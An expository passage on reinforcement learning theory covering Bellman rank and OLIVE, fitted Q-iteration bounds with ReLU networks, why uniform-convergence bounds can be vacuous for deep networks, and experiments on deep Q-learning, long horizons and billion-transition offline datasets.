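In the example of an agent on a 25-cell grid that sees random camera images, the Bellman rank is at most 25. The policy of g determines only how likely each cell is at step h, and the average error of f within a cell doesn't depend on g. Each entry in the table is therefore a sum of 25 products, one per cell, however many images there are. In the one-decision problem with a million actions, the Bellman rank is 1, and the difficulty comes from the number of actions, which enters the bounds separately.

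OLIVE, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, uses this structure to eliminate functions:

1. Among the remaining functions, pick the f that predicts the highest return from the start.
2. Run its greedy policy. If its average errors E(f,f,h) add up to nearly zero, stop and return this policy.
3. Otherwise choose a step h where the error is large, collect trajectories that follow the policy up to h and then take a random action, and use them to estimate E(g,f,h) for every remaining g.
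4. Remove every g whose estimated error is large, and repeat.

Q* always survives, because its average error is zero under every policy. When OLIVE stops, the returned policy earns nearly what f predicted, and f predicted at least as much as Q*. Without estimation errors, the vectors of all surviving functions are orthogonal to the directions tested so far at step h, so a survivor with a nonzero average error at that step must add a direction outside their span. This can happen at most M times per step, which limits the number of repetitions. With 25 cells and 20 steps, OLIVE would stop after at most 500 eliminations.

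In step 3, uniform convergence still lets OLIVE estimate the errors of all remaining functions from one batch of trajectories, whose size is proportional to ln|F|. The total number of trajectories is a polynomial in M, H, the number of actions and ln|F|, divided by ε². The theorem requires realizability but not completeness. OLIVE averages the Bellman errors without squaring them, so the label noise cancels, and it can collect new data wherever a function may be wrong. A learner with a fixed log can't collect new data, and Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and good coverage are not enough for such a learner.

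OLIVE is not designed to limit the reward lost during learning. Running it first and then following its policy gives a total loss of order n^(2/3) over n trajectories. Dong and colleagues reduce this to order √n by replacing the random actions with a more careful elimination of actions and by matching the precision of each elimination to the size of the error found. For a million trajectories, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000, ignoring factors polynomial in M, H, the number of actions and ln|F|.

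## The bounds compared with experiments and neural networks

The FQI theorem assumes exact regressions, a complete class that is small relative to the data, and data that cover every policy. Deep Q-learning uses neural networks with up to hundreds of millions of weights, trained with a limited number of gradient steps. In experiments, some of these departures hurt and others help.

### What an experiment can test

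A worst-case bound has to hold for the hardest problem that meets its conditions, so good results on an easier problem are no evidence against it. Ernst and colleagues' success in training a car to climb a hill from 58,090 tuples is therefore consistent with a theorem that can require 13 billion. The constants come from the proof technique, and no experiment of this kind can confirm or refute them.

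Scaling is easier to test. An experimenter can change the amount of data, the horizon or the coverage while holding the rest fixed, and measure the error. If the error levels off above zero as data grow, one of the theorem's premises must have failed, because together they imply that the error goes to zero. The usual causes are an incomplete function class and imperfect training, which more data cannot fix.

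Jiang and Xie warn against treating the horizon and coverage terms as constants, as researchers in neighbouring fields commonly do when they highlight only the dependence on ε. For example, importance sampling looks fine in an asymptotic analysis because the analysis hides its factor of A^H. Yin and colleagues also review instance-dependent bounds, which make sharper predictions because they replace worst-case quantities with properties of the specific problem.

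### Rates for ReLU networks

Fan and colleagues derived a rate for FQI with ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with the function max(u, 0). They assumed that states lie in an r-dimensional cube and that, for every network f in the class, Tf is β-smooth, which roughly means that Tf has β bounded derivatives.

The rate comes from balancing two errors. A suitable network with N nonzero weights approximates a β-smooth function to within about N^(−β/r), so its squared approximation error is N^(−2β/r). The squared sampling error is about N/n. The two are equal when N = n^(r/(2β+r)), and the policy's error then shrinks like

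|A| · n^(−β/(2β+r)),

apart from logarithms and the usual factors for coverage and horizon. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no regression method can improve on this power of n for β-smooth functions in general.

With ten state variables and β = 1, the rate is n^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. With a thousand variables, ten times as much data reduces the error by only 0.2%. If the targets have a simpler structure, such as each Tf being a sum of one-variable functions, the rate improves to n^(−1/3) for any number of variables, and halving the error takes eight times as much data.

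Fan and colleagues point out that their smoothness assumption can hold even for deterministic transitions, because ReLU networks are continuous with bounded slope. However, the theorem keeps the smoothness constants fixed as n grows, and a large network can be very steep even if each weight's magnitude is limited to 1, as theirs are.

The networks in the theorem are also unlike those in common use. For a million tuples, ten variables and β = 1, the formula gives about 100,000 nonzero weights, or one for every ten tuples. In the theorem, each round finds the exact least-squares fit over all possible placements of the nonzero weights. Each round also uses a fresh batch, though the 2026 analysis by Lin and colleagues allows reused data.

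### More weights than data

A bound is vacuous if it allows every possible outcome. For a network with p weights stored in 32 bits each, ln|F| is at most about 22p. The squared error of a round can never exceed Vmax², and with this value of ln|F|, the bound for reused data falls below Vmax² only when there are more than about 470 tuples per weight. One of the largest offline experiments, described below, trained models with 17 million to 591 million weights on a billion tuples, or 59 to 1.7 tuples per weight.

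Bounds based on counting labellings have the same problem. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, so for depth d, width h and m examples the usual bound is of order dh/√m. With five layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 images, this is about 21, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks which classify real images well can also be trained to fit random labels perfectly. A class that fits every labelling of the sample has the largest possible Rademacher complexity. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes bounds based on VC dimension, covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and weight norms as vacuous at practical scale.

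Many researchers responded by measuring the weights that training finds, for example by their distance from the random starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds that use such measurements on handwritten digits. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024, one example at a time, until 99% of the training data had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew like m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by 63% and made the bounds almost five times larger.

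The bounds grew because the norms did, with the distance from the starting point increasing at least as fast as m^0.4. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) finds no strong evidence that the bounds fail because networks have unusually large margins only around their training points.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could work with a better choice of function class. They constructed a problem in which it fails even for the smallest useful class, which contains only the functions the algorithm produces.

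Suppose we have m = 1,000 examples with labels y of +1 or −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a million noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians whose squares add up to about 32. The algorithm starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which makes its weight vector the sum of y·x over the training examples.

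On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output, and the noise adds a random term with a standard deviation of about 1. The output therefore has the wrong sign for about 4 new inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the noise also matches the copy of itself in the weights, which adds 32y, so the output is about 36y.

If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training inputs and keep the labels, the output becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example in the reversed sample wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original.

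A uniform convergence bound may exclude a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ, but this set must be the same for all functions. Excluding the reversed version of every possible training sample would exclude nearly all samples. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore almost 1, even though every classifier in the class has a risk of almost 0.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar failure in a trained network. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units and learned to classify points in 1,000 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1. As the number of training examples m grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like m^(−0.5). Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that gradient training finds boundaries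 that are simple on a large scale but have small distortions around the training points.

The result doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which concerns learning under every distribution. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. The single-round proof for FQI uses only one direction, that the excess risk can't be much larger than its average on the sample. The reversed sample doesn't violate this, because the classifier's error there is higher than its risk. With noisy labels, however, a network that fits every label exactly has an average excess loss of minus the noise variance. Any one-sided bound that covers this network must be at least as large as that variance, so it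 cannot show that the regression error goes to zero.

### Replies

The reply closest to FQI is *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), which studies least-squares linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples. The algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that fits all labels exactly. Under conditions on the features known as benign overfitting, the risk of this fit approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible value. Yet the paper proves that over any class likely to contain the fitted function, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk does not settle below 1.5 times the noise variance.

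They address this by applying uniform convergence to the function that the same algorithm would have learned from noiseless labels. This function belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds. They then separately bound how much the noise changes the fit. The first version of the paper claimed this under weaker conditions on the features, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected proof requires the original benign conditions.

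*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead compares only functions that fit the observed sample exactly. This class changes with the sample, so a reversed sample does not prevent a useful bound. The paper bounds the risk of all such functions at once using the Gaussian width of the class, which measures how well its members can align with a random Gaussian vector. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the bound recovers known results on benign overfitting.

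Both replies show that uniform convergence can still be part of a proof when a model fits its training data exactly, but they don't cover regression on labels that come from an earlier fit to the same data. In FQI, noise that a network memorizes in one round can enter the next round's labels.

### Experiments with known answers

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran FQI on eight problems small enough to compute Q* exactly, including grids with up to 4,096 cells and a simplified pendulum. Their Q-functions were two-layer ReLU networks. One version of FQI used the true transitions and fitted all state-action pairs, so it had no sampling error. The other versions used samples, either newly drawn or stored in a replay memory.

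An experiment without sampling error compared the function FQI found with the best approximation to Q* that the same network could represent. For small networks the gap was often large. In the theory's terms, these networks were much closer to realizability than to completeness. Larger networks narrowed the gap and gave higher returns.

The networks did overfit when trained on samples. Fu and colleagues took the sequence of targets from a normal run, refitted them with different amounts of data, and measured the true error each time. More data lowered the error, and training on the replay memory gave the lowest error, although some of its data came from older policies. Larger networks still gave better policies, because small networks' poor approximation hurt more than their reduced overfitting helped. This fits the theorem, whose bound multiplies the inherent Bellman error by a large factor.

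The benefit of replay is qualitatively consistent with the theory that reusing one large data set is better than splitting it. However, the data in the replay memory came from the learner's own changing policies, so this is not a direct test of the theory.

Moving targets did little harm in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, who slowed the targets down by averaging each new one, with weight α, with the previous estimate. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each round multiplies the error by 0.999 at best, instead of 0.99, so convergence takes ten times as many rounds. In most cases the full update (α = 1) was fastest and reached the best result, and only the two smallest networks did slightly better with slow targets.

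Only 0.9% of the runs with networks diverged, meaning that their largest value exceeded ten times a reference value. Fu and colleagues argue that estimates from linear functions can't grow without limit if the data include every state-action pair. The two-state process of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, whose data cover both states, is a counterexample. Their proof assumes that the fitting error in each round stays below a fixed limit, but in that process the error grows with the weight. The low rate of divergence was therefore observed for these problems and networks but isn't guaranteed in general.

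The evidence on coverage is mixed. In experiments with known transitions, weightings that spread over many state-action pairs gave the highest returns, which is consistent with the concentrability coefficient. With replay, sampling error and networks of 64 units per layer, uniform weighting reached a normalized return of only 0.25, compared with 0.39 for weighting by the current policy's visits and 0.21 for weighting by the optimal policy's visits. Reweighting a replay memory cannot add states that it lacks, so this second comparison is weaker evidence about coverage.

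### Gradient training instead of exact minimization

For neural networks, minimizing the squared error is a non-convex problem, and Fan and colleagues assume that each round solves it. If training stops at an average squared error of η·Vmax² above the minimum, the squared error of the round can rise by up to 2η·Vmax². For C = 10 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case bound then keeps the resulting loss below a tenth of Vmax only if η is about 10⁻⁸ or less.

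In some special cases, a proof does not need to assume that training reaches the minimum. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) replaces the training problem for two-layer networks with a convex problem that has the same minimum, and derives a sample complexity from it. Very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave like kernel methods with fixed features, and their training also provably reaches the minimum.

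Exact minimization may not even be desirable. When Fu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per collected sample, intermediate values worked best. With too few steps, learning was slow, and with too many, the learner often improved quickly and then overfitted. They also trained each round to convergence and then selected the intermediate network with the lowest true Bellman error or the highest return. This gave a modest improvement, but the rule can't be used in practice because it requires information the learner doesn't have. Stopping early limits the functions that training can reach, so the function class that matters for overfitting may be much smaller than the set of all networks of that size.

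The reachable class can also shrink during learning. In 2020 Aviral Kumar and colleagues found that when a network is repeatedly fitted to targets from its own earlier versions, the features in its last hidden layer become increasingly redundant, which they measured as a fall in the rank of the feature matrix. Returns usually fell with the rank, both on fixed data sets and when the learner collected its own data. The FQI theorem has no term for this because it assumes every round chooses from the same class F. A network that has lost features may no longer be able to fit a later target Tf that a freshly initialized one could.

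### Long horizons and a billion transitions

Fu and colleagues tested problems with short paths. Crossing their largest grid takes 126 moves if no walls are in the way. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested much longer tasks with up to a billion logged transitions, a thousand times the usual size. The four simulated robot tasks were rearranging cubes, solving a button puzzle in each of two sizes, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze.

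They removed other difficulties where they could, giving the agents exact positions instead of images and test goals that resembled those in the data. The same data-collecting programs produced enough coverage to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew from a million transitions to a billion, and all four methods failed completely on the hardest cube task.

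Models with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, improved results on some tasks but didn't master them. Changing the learning rate, batch size, architecture or number of gradient steps made no substantial difference overall. These methods are more elaborate than FQI, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model trained for longer might still do better. But the theory predicts a plateau when each round leaves an error that more data cannot remove and a long horizon multiplies that error.

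A smaller experiment isolates this effect. In a "combination lock", H states stand in a row, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step has a cost of 1 until the agent reaches the end. The data cover all the states evenly, so missing data cannot explain a failure.

Park and colleagues compared ordinary DQN, whose labels contain one observed reward, with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before estimating the rest. Q* is the same for both. With H = 4,096, information from the end passes through 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second. If every estimate adds an error of the same size and sign, the total error at the start is 64 times larger in the first version.

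As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the performance of ordinary DQN dropped faster than that of the other version. The error each version made in fitting its own labels, which uniform convergence controls, was about the same. But ordinary DQN was much further from Q*, and its errors grew with the distance from the end. Larger networks and slower updates helped little.

Adding several observed rewards to each label also substantially improved one of the standard methods on many of the robot tasks, with the network and the rest of the training objective unchanged. The hardest cube task instead needed a policy that first picks a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. Splitting the policy this way improved even imitation learning on some tasks. Imitation learning estimates no values, so accumulating value errors are only part of the difficulty with long horizons.

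Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both values and policies. It was the only method with nontrivial success on all four tasks, but it still didn't master them with a billion transitions. Labels with many observed rewards also have a drawback that doesn't show up in the combination lock. They credit each action with whatever the logged policy did next, so they are accurate only if the logged behaviour is close to optimal over those steps.
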